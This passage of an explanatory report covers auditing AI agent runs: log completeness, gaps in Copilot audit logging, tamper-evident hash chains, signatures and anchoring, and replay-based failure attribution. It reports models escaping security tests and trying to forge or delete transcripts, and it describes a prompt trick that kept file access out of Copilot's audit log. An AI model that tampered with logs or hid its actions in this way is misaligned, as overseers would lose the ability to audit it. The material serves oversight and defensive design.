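If step 4b is missing, the trace shows a failed income query followed by the conclusion that the customer cannot afford the new limit. Coverage falls to 6/7, or about 0.86. An investigator might notice the gap or wrongly conclude that B ignored the customer's income.

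Software can also merge a failed call and its retry into one successful entry. Step 4a then disappears and coverage is again 6/7, but the trace looks complete because it shows an ordinary query to source 2. A program that checks the rule would wrongly report that the agent complied, which is worse than giving no verdict. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of phases does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software may have to mark explicitly where each phase begins and ends.

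Now suppose that both steps are back in the trace but the approval column is gone. The record shows the error and the switch, but not whether an officer agreed. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a field needed to decide a rule is missing from every entry that could bear on that rule, the result is ⊥ (undecidable) rather than "comply" or "violate". This follows from the definition of a verdict, which requires every needed field. Adding entries of the same format does not supply the missing one. At 2,000 requests a day and 40 steps each, the bank would accumulate about 29 million entries a year and still be unable to check any run against its approval rule. If three of its ten rules depended on approvals, it could decide at most seven.

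The paper says that this is not a deep result, and it holds only if the field is indispensable. The timing alone cannot show whether the officer approved the switch. B changed sources as soon as the first query failed, so the officer would hardly have had time to respond, but the officer might have given standing approval the month before. An email could settle the question, but it would be evidence from outside the log. The result also applies only to rules that a program can check from recorded fields, so it does not cover a rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", which requires judgement about content.

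Developers therefore need to know the rules before they design the log. If the bank starts recording approvals now, it still can't add them to earlier entries.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its record reaches a minimum score on each measure, and they leave the minimums to whoever uses the system. A record that omits one of 40 steps has a coverage of 0.975 and would pass most thresholds, even if the missing step decided the case.

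### How complete logs are in practice

There is little direct evidence of what agent logs contain, and much of it comes from public descriptions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about agents, such as research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37 (59%), partly present in 23 and unclear in three. These figures show that developers commonly make some kind of trace, but not how much of a run it captures. According to the paper, a recorded call also does not establish who authorised it, whether a check came first or what happens if someone disputes its effect.

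Studies of tools and code point to similar gaps. Nian and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 17 tools for observing agents, which warns that links between steps may be missing. They judge that the survey's framework partly meets the first three of their conditions and does not address responsibility or integrity. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) reports on an older study of 110 open-source machine-learning applications, in which developers wrote the most logging statements for training and the fewest for deployment. Those applications were not agents, and a few well-placed statements can record more than many poor ones. Still, the pattern is unfortunate for anyone investigating a complaint, because the events in question happen after deployment.

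A more reliable test is to perform a known action and check whether it appears in the log. The security-training company Pistachio did this more or less by accident in 2025 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally shows that Copilot accessed it on the user's behalf. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that on 4 July one of the company's staff found that this entry was sometimes missing. Asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to keep the access out of the log. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without leaving the usual record.

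Microsoft rated the fault "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It told Pistachio that it did not plan to inform customers, and heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had told neither those affected nor the public. According to Pistachio, another researcher had disclosed the same problem to Microsoft a year earlier. Pistachio extrapolated from its own tests that the log of any organisation with Copilot licences was probably wrong. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries. The OECD's incident record, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), mentions no specific harm, though missing entries would make such harm difficult to discover.

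The fault also shows why it matters where access is recorded. Copilot accessed the file the same way each time, but whether an entry appeared depended on how it presented its answer. If the file store had kept a separate record of every time a program opened a document, that record would not have depended on how the user worded the request.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a second case, in Microsoft's product for building agents. The researchers created an agent, performed actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. The log did not include changes to how users prove their identity, changes to the conversation logging settings, or the sharing and publishing of the agent. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log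 and extracted its data without leaving a record of the changes.

Microsoft fixed the four gaps by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the repair. In November, log entries for two of the four were missing again. Entries for one of them later reappeared some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells products that monitor such logs, but its method is simple enough for others to repeat. A single test at installation would not have caught the relapse in Copilot Studio, so the bank could run a test request every week, with a deliberate data-source failure, and check that both attempts appear in the log.

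### Traces that cross company boundaries

Even if every company in the card-limit run logged its own part perfectly, the logs might be hard to combine. The bank runs the first agent, another vendor might supply the second, and the credit service is a separate business. Each system has to pass the run's identifier to the next so that their records can be linked. OpenTelemetry has conventions for passing it through MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, but Wang of TrueFoundry cautions that not every MCP implementation follows them. If the credit service discards the identifier, the bank's trace ends with the query, and someone has to match the two records by time and customer name.

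The companies may also use different formats. Arthur's *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap* describes OpenInference, which was designed specifically for language models and agents and competes with the OpenTelemetry conventions. OpenTelemetry's format is also still changing. It had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Wang. Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive versions, including one that renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry has told the makers of older instrumentation not to switch versions by default, to avoid disrupting existing users, so a search for the new name can miss entries from an agent that still uses the old one.

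Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that log entries with the same structure may still mean different things. For example, instrumentation may record "openai" in the provider field when another company runs the model, because several companies offer models through an interface that OpenAI introduced. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and suggests that the model name and server address may help identify the system in use.

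Some links disappear because people and programs copy results without their history. Nian and colleagues point to reports, emails and ticketing systems that keep an agent's text but strip the data about how the agent produced it. If B's conclusion reached the bank as a sentence in an email, A's log would contain the words "not affordable" but no record of the two income queries.

Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and event formats, so that each organisation can keep its own trail and refer to the others' entries. This would make the records easier to combine, but the bank would still need access to the vendor's and the credit service's entries, which may contain trade secrets or other customers' data. Nian and colleagues say it is an open problem how several organisations could reach a joint verdict when none holds the complete record.

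## How a log is protected against alteration

Even a complete log is weak evidence if someone could have changed it. If the bank keeps the card-limit trace in an ordinary database, an administrator can edit or delete an entry without leaving any sign. This seems to be normal. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that makes changes to stored traces detectable.

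The bank, an intruder hiding a break-in, or the agent itself might tamper with the log. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, recounts an incident in which models escaped from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from altering records on its own machines. The methods below therefore aim mostly to detect alterations.

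### Append-only storage

The simplest protection is storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Many products enforce this rule in software on ordinary disks. This stops an agent or a clerk, but an administrator with full access can switch the rule off, change an entry and switch the rule back on without leaving any trace in the entries.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

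### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives an unrelated one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash or recover an input from its hash. Most designs for agent logs use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes.

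A hash chain links each entry to everything before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || e<sub>i</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the entry, H is the hash function and || joins the two pieces of data. The starting value h<sub>0</sub> is fixed. In the open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues wrote to demonstrate their audit trail, it is the word "GENESIS". The library stores each entry with its own hash and the previous one. A checking program later recomputes the chain and reports how many entries it examined and where it found the first mismatch.

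The software must always write an event in exactly the same format. If one system writes the customer's income as "1900" and another as "1,900.00", the hashes differ although nobody has tampered with anything. Brömme therefore treats the choice of a fixed format as part of the security design.

### Changing one entry in the card-limit run

Three entries from the bank's trace are enough to show how the chain works:

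- e<sub>1</sub>: the second agent queries income source 1 and gets no reply.
- e<sub>2</sub>: the second agent queries income source 2 and gets €1,900 a month; approval: none.
- e<sub>3</sub>: the first agent refuses the increase.

Suppose their hashes are h<sub>1</sub> = 7c1e, h<sub>2</sub> = a94b and h<sub>3</sub> = 03d8 (invented values, much shorter than real ones). After the customer complains, a bank employee changes the approval in e<sub>2</sub> from "none" to "credit officer" so that the switch of source appears to follow the bank's rules. The altered entry has the hash 5f62. To check an entry, the auditor's program joins it to the previous entry's stored hash, hashes the combination and compares the result with the entry's own stored hash.

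| What the employee changes | Check of e<sub>1</sub> | Check of e<sub>2</sub> | Check of e<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| e<sub>2</sub> | Passes | Fails: 5f62, not a94b | Passes |
| e<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> | Passes | Passes | Fails: e6b0, not 03d8 |
| e<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Replacing h<sub>2</sub> only moves the failure to the next entry. Once the employee has also replaced h<sub>3</sub>, every check passes. The employee needs no secret to do this, because anyone can compute a hash. The only remaining sign is that the chain now ends in e6b0 instead of 03d8, which only someone who recorded the old value can notice.

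A long chain adds little protection, because links can be recomputed quickly. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a paper on securing agents' actions, reports that adding a link took less than 15 microseconds (millionths of a second). At that speed, an employee could recompute a year of the bank's entries, 29 million in total, in about seven minutes.

Entries at the end are even easier to remove. If the employee deletes e<sub>3</sub>, the checks of e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> still pass. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes shared security checks for agents from different organisations, tested a chain of signed entries. The check caught altered entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A chain alone therefore cannot show that the most recent entries are all present, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying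 the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the trail.

### Signatures and changing keys

Digital signatures prevent someone from recomputing the hash chain unnoticed. The logging software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key can still compute a new hash but cannot sign it.

The agent must not have the private key either. If the key were in a file on a machine where the agent can run commands, the agent could sign forged entries. A separate program or device should therefore do the signing. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), the original paper on the Aegis program for intercepting tool calls, describes such an arrangement. The paper treats the language model as untrusted and the Aegis software as trusted. The software signs the record of each call with a key specific to that agent and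 adds the record to a SHA-256 chain.

An intruder who steals the key could still re-sign old entries. To prevent this, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, that the logging machine should keep changing its key. In a simple version, the machine uses a key k<sub>1</sub> to compute an authentication code for the first entry. It then uses a hash function H to derive the next key, k<sub>2</sub> = H(k<sub>1</sub>), and erases k<sub>1</sub>. An intruder who breaks in at the thousandth entry finds k<sub>1000</sub> and can compute all later keys, but cannot reverse the hash function to obtain k<sub>999</sub>. The intruder therefore cannot forge the earlier entries, but any entry written after the break-in may be false. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a method that takes little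 computation and prevents the intruder from either forging or reading entries written before the break-in.

In the simple version, an auditor needs k<sub>1</sub> to check the codes, and anyone with k<sub>1</sub> can also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) showed how to separate creating a log from verifying it, so that the public can check it.

### Hash trees

Checking one entry in a chain is laborious. To connect e<sub>2</sub> to the latest hash, an auditor needs every later entry, or at least a hash of each. In the bank's log, most of those entries concern other customers.

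A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes the proof much shorter. Suppose a log has four entries. The software hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes these in pairs, p = H(a || b) and q = H(c || d), and computes the root, H(p || q). To prove that the entry behind b belongs to the log, the bank provides the entry, a and q. The auditor computes b from the entry, p from a and b, and the root from p and q. If the result equals the root the auditor already has, the entry belongs to the log. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the other three entries.

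Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. With a chain, the same proof would take about half a million hashes on average. Crosby and Wallach built a tree over 80 million real log events and could prove with about 3 kilobytes of data that any one of them was present. A chain would need about 800 megabytes.

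The tree also lets the operator prove that today's log contains yesterday's entries unchanged, so an auditor only has to keep yesterday's root, not a copy of the log. The operator can also delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which matters when a log contains a lot of personal data.

### An operator who holds every key

Signatures and changing keys protect the log against people who lack the keys. The bank created the keys, and it could have kept a copy of k<sub>1</sub> before the software erased the original. With that copy, the bank can write the false approval into e<sub>2</sub>, compute 5f62 and e6b0, sign both and give the result to the auditor. All the hashes match and the signatures are genuine. A hash tree does not help, because the bank can rebuild that too.

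Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that NovaFabric, a system for sealing the records of agent runs, has the same weakness. Whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. So the bank's log could reach the highest of Nian and colleagues' four levels, and the bank could still rewrite it.

The bank could also keep both versions and show one to the customer and the other to the regulator. Each version would pass every check on its own. The customer and the regulator could detect the deception only by comparing their final hashes.

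### Publishing the latest hash

Anchoring remedies this by putting the latest hash, or the root of the latest tree, where the bank cannot change it. If the bank had sent 03d8 to an outside party on the day of the refusal, a rebuilt chain ending in e6b0 would not match. The outside party would receive only a hash, so it would learn nothing about the customer. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a framework for agents that test computer security, lists seven kinds of tampering that a log should expose. One of them, a complete rebuild, is detectable only with anchoring.

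*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that chains an agent's actions, gathers every 100 of them into a hash tree and publishes the tree's root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. The paper compares this with three alternatives. The operator can issue signed summaries of its log, but an auditor then has to trust the signing key. The operator can also submit the root to a transparency log, an append-only public list, or to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. In both cases, the auditor relies on whoever runs the service.

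The researchers who built the blockchain system consider a chain with write-once storage enough for an internal audit. They accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. A blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. Two companies whose agents have dealt with each other only once might be in that position, while the bank and its regulator could easily agree on a timestamping authority.

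Even with anchoring, the bank can rewrite anything it has recorded since the last hash was published. At 80,000 entries a day, publishing a hash after every 100 would limit that window to less than two minutes on average, so it would close long before any complaint arrived. But the bank could delay publication, so someone has to check that hashes are published on time. If the bank loses or withholds entries, the outside party cannot restore them from the hash, which shows only that some log existed.

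Someone also has to carry out the comparison. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows that nobody will audit a particular hash can tamper with the entries behind it. They propose that the systems that send events to the log pass the hashes they receive to independent auditors, who compare them and demand proofs. The auditors do not have to check everything, as long as the operator cannot predict what they will skip.

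### Measured detection and cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. In this test, a fork is a second version of the log that differs from the original from some point onward.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
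| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain caught 90% of the edits because one of the ten positions tested was the last entry. In this system, an entry contains the hash of its predecessor but not its own, so the chain cannot reveal a change to the last entry. If the researchers had tested all 10,000 positions, the chain would have caught 99.99% of the edits. The edits were also naive because they left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputes those hashes can change any entry without the chain revealing it. The fork is the closest to what a dishonest bank would do, and only anchoring exposed it.

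The protection required little computing time and storage. An ordinary log took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the complete system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Most of the extra storage went to more detailed entries, not to the hashes. For the bank's 80,000 entries a day, the complete system would use about 4 seconds of computing and 41 megabytes. Publishing the roots would cost about $1.84 a day on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or about $5,500 a day on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine the computation measured for each publication on a test network with assumed fees, which fluctuate.

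Signing takes longer than chaining. *Authenticated Workflows* reports about 102 microseconds to create a signature and 89 to check one. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the security checks on a request with one tool call, including checks of the agent's identity, took about 174 microseconds on a laptop.

The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in Aegis is much longer, but most of it comes from work other than protecting the log. Yuan and colleagues measured 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of them and at most 23.1 for 99%. This includes extracting the text of each request, sending it to the gateway and back, scanning it for signs of danger and applying the rules. The researchers did not time signing and chaining separately, but if these took as long as in *Authenticated Workflows*, they would account for about 0.12 milliseconds.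 A company that wants only a protected log would therefore wait far less than one that also wants to block dangerous calls. Ojewale and colleagues published no timings for their library, but they argue that it is practical because developers have to add little code.

These costs are too low to justify leaving a log unprotected. It is probably harder to find an outside party that will both keep the hashes and check them.

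### What a valid chain proves

If the bank's chain is intact and ends in the hash that a timestamping authority received at 10:05, the entries have the same content and order as those the bank had committed to by then. The approval field was therefore not changed after 10:05, but the entries may already have been inaccurate or incomplete.

An entry can be false from the start. If source 2 returned €2,900 but faulty software recorded €1,900, the chain would preserve the wrong figure just as it would the correct one. Brömme warns that compromised logging software could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

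Events that were never recorded do not break the chain either. If the software had failed to record the query to source 2, every check would still pass. NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but its records contained on average only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios should have produced, because it did not yet capture some categories of event. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not aim to ensure that every event is recorded. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that the gateway was running unmodified code, which would make the recorder harder to bypass.

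A valid chain also does not show that the bank's rules allowed an action. The original e<sub>2</sub>, whose approval field reads "none", is a valid record of a breach. If the field read "credit officer", that would still be only text that the bank's software wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. If only the officer held the key, the bank could not forge the approval, either at the time or afterwards.

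## Reconstructing a run and finding the step that failed

Even with a complete and unaltered log of the card-limit run, an investigator still has to work out why the customer did not get the higher limit. The investigator puts the entries in order, establishes who delegated what, and compares each action with the bank's rules. Software can do most of this. Finding the step that caused the refusal is harder, because it depends on what would have happened if that step had gone differently.

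### From entries to an account

The links between entries show which step started which, and the recorded times give the order, but times from different companies may not agree. The second agent queried income source 2 at 10:02:39, and the first agent refused the request at 10:02:46. If the income service's clock runs ten seconds fast, its record puts the query after the refusal. The investigator can correct this by matching the service's record with the bank's entry for the same call.

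The next task is to recover the chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe chains that go from a user through an agent, a skill (a packaged set of instructions) and a tool to an outside service, sometimes with a human approval in between. In the card-limit run, the bank's policy authorised the first agent to handle the request. That agent asked the second to check affordability, and the second chose source 2, which nobody at the bank had asked for.

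Comparing the actions with the rules shows that the second agent switched sources without the required approval. This does not yet explain the refusal. If source 1 would have returned the same income, the customer would have been refused anyway.

### Why order in time is not cause

The first agent could have refused because of the credit score, the income figure from source 2, or the second agent's summary that the new limit was not affordable. The trace shows that the score and the summary were both in the first agent's context when it refused, but not which of them it relied on. Nian and colleagues note that traces generally leave out such dependencies, so an investigator has to infer them. Any reason the agent wrote down may be inaccurate.

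Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished trace cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Reading more traces does not solve this problem. An earlier study they cite derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces, but one of them, failed verification, also appeared frequently in successful runs.

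The usual remedy is a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have changed if one step had been different. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use it to define a decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sup>(i,t)</sup> be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

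Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Suppose the bank could repeat the card-limit run with one change at a time, and obtained these invented results:

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| Better credit score | Refused |
| Income of €2,900 from source 1 instead of €1,900 from source 2 | Approved |
| Summary adds that the income came from an unapproved source | Sent to a credit officer |

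The credit score made no difference, while the data source and the summary both did. Under the definition above, the switch of source is the decisive error because it came first, and the second agent is responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failure to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Under that rule, the first agent would be at fault if the bank had told it to check where its data came from. The test results are the same in both cases, so an investigation also needs a decision about who was supposed to check what.

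Changing one step at a time can also miss a cause. If the low score and the unaffordable limit were each enough for a refusal, correcting only one would not change the refusal, so neither would count as decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of changes to the other steps.

A test that rewrites the summary should leave its apparent source unchanged. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same wording appeared as their own reasoning. The first agent might likewise treat "not affordable" differently depending on who seems to have written it.

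### Changing one step and running the agent again

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, carried out counterfactual tests in a simulated back office of an online shop. They collected 62 runs in which agents had repeatedly failed at tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A language model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. Software then restored the simulation to its state just before that step, executed the replacement and let the original agent continue. It did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score, causal repair, is

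success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

The placebo is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers restarted the runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five runs that no model could repair. In another run, nine models replaced an incomplete email at step 43, which raised the success rate from one in five to at least four in five. One model changed a refund at step 42 instead, and the success rate fell from three in five to zero. The two diagnoses were one step apart in the log, and only the replay showed that the second was useless.

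A repair can succeed without correcting the original mistake, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, because a later action may undo the damage. That may be enough for the bank's engineers, but an auditor who has to assign responsibility needs to know where the problem began.

The researchers also tested whether models that diagnose a failure well can prevent it. A model watched each run live and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair was 45.2 points when it read the failed runs afterwards but 30.6 when it watched them live. In the live test, it often intervened too early, telling the agent to read something and leaving the later decision to the agent. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference. Models that read the runs afterwards had the advantage of knowing that the run had failed.

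### What an exact replay needs

The simulated shop was built for replay, so every tool gave the same reply to the same request in the same state. Replaying a run on a bank's systems is harder. The model samples its output at random, and its output may still vary if it is set to always choose the most probable token. The server may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that may differ. By the time the customer complains, the provider may also have replaced the model, source 1 may be working again and her income may have changed. A rerun on the live systems would also query the credit service and email the customer a second time.

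To repeat the run exactly, the bank would have to store:

- the full context the model received at each step, including instructions and tool descriptions
- the model itself, or guaranteed access to the same version, with its sampling settings
- every reply from a database or outside service, including errors and delays
- the contents of files and databases when the run began
- the state of the running programs, including their random number generators and the time on their clocks

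The bank can reproduce the original run without running the model by feeding the model's recorded outputs to the tools. But if the investigator changes a step, the recorded outputs after it no longer apply, and the model has to generate new ones.

Even a careful copy can omit something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed, and all 24 matched once the researchers restored it. The experiment shows that agreement between reruns is not evidence that they match the original. The differences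 never changed the final grade, and the experiment used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, so it does not show how much they would affect a real agent. In the card-limit case, though, a rerun in which source 1 happened to reply would skip the event under investigation.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the recording in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were minor and affected only the printed output. Ignoring that output, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the reset. But four runs replayed with the original settings left different data in the database, even though their output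 and test results matched the recording. An investigator who compared only the output and test results would have taken these for exact replays.

### What a statistical replay can show

If an exact replay is impossible, the investigator can run the agent many times with and without the change and compare the results. *Causal Agent Replay* does this by resampling a chosen step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, though its author has validated it only on synthetic cases.

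Suppose the bank runs its agent 100 times with an income of €1,900 and gets 90 refusals, then 100 times with €2,900 and gets 20. The difference is 70 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. The 95% margin is therefore about ±10 points. With only five runs of each kind and the same refusal rates, it would be about ±44.

Such a result would be strong evidence that the income figure affects the agent's decisions. It would not prove that this customer would have received the higher limit, because the agent still refused 20 of the 100 requests with the higher income, and nobody can tell whether hers would have been among them. If the provider has changed the model since the refusal, the model the bank tested may also weigh income differently from the one that refused her.

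Pakhomov and Nijkamp suspect that exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on a provider's servers. They want researchers to measure how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run before drawing conclusions from a changed one. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

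### Who&When and TRAIL

Because replay takes a lot of resources, most researchers studying failure attribution (identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to go wrong) test whether a language model can find the mistake just by reading the log. Zhang and colleagues created the first widely used dataset, Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions that required several steps, such as searching the web. An algorithm assembled some of these systems, and one was a mature system that people had designed by hand.

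Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are careful judgements, but nobody replayed the runs to confirm them.

The researchers had GPT-4o search each log in three ways: reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5% correct on average, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for identifying the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and was close to zero for identifying the exact step in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

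The methods did better when their results were combined across failures. For the hand-designed system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A bank could therefore use such a method to learn which of its agents needs improvement, but it would be unwise to rely on it to answer one customer's complaint.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), introduced the same month, allows for several errors in a trace instead of assuming a single decisive one. Its 148 traces come from general question answering and software repair, and human annotators marked every error they found. Zhao and colleagues give the total as 841, or almost six per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at finding and classifying the errors.

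### What raised the scores in 2026

One improvement came from more complete logs. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably identify the fault from such a log. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from three agent systems with full inputs, outputs, tool calls and system descriptions. A model that could search these traces identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system descriptions, its accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. When it had the full traces and could also rerun the system to test possible faults, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

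These figures are from tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the model that only read the traces found the right step 26.1% of the time. OpenTelemetry leaves out the inputs by default, so their effect matters to anyone who keeps that setting.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made another improvement by tracing how information moves through a run. A model first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, follows their sources and consequences, and chooses the mistake that best explains the failure. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooks an entry in it at step 16, and the system gives a wrong count at step 19. The links lead from the wrong count back to step 16, where the second agent misread correct data.

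On all 184 Who&When failures, this method named the agent correctly in 72.3% of cases and the step in 52.7%. The same model, GLM-5.2, found only 17.9% of the steps when it read each log all at once, so most of the gain came from the method. *FALAT* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with another search that follows dependencies. On the longer logs from the hand-designed system, that search found 29.1% of the decisive steps. OpenAI's o1, reading step by step, found 13.8% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Larger models alone did not reliably improve the results.

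The highest scores come from artificial mistakes and are much less impressive than they look. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs in which researchers caused an error at a known step, so nobody has to label the failed step by hand. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on such runs to compare the wording of the steps and rank them by how suspicious they look. The program found 90.9% of the artificial errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared methods on AFTraj, which has both artificial and natural failures. The first two rows of the table compare different datasets, while the last two come from the same test.

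| Method | Correct step, artificial errors | Correct step, natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Word classifier that sees one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The word classifier cannot compare a step with the rest of the run, so it must be recognising how artificial errors are phrased. The two groups in AFTraj also contain different kinds of tasks, which may account for some of the gap. Xu and Gao found a simpler clue in one part of Who&When Pro. The recorded reasoning stopped right after the artificial error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added harmless reasoning after the error. The scores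 of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

Shortcuts can work on natural failures too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Many of the agents had given up, and the labels put the mistake at the point where they stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failures in simulated customer service, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66, or 11%. In the others, the goal was still within reach when the agent stopped. Many failures therefore have no step that made success impossible, and a model that names one may mislead the investigator.

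### Logs that corrected evaluation results

Researchers who compare agents face a simpler version of the bank's problem. A low score alone does not show whether the model, the software around it or the test caused it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) evaluated agents in 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, coding, science and customer service. The researchers had already paid for the evaluations when an automated analysis of the logs uncovered a major bug in the software that connected models to TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the effects of the bug for differences between models.

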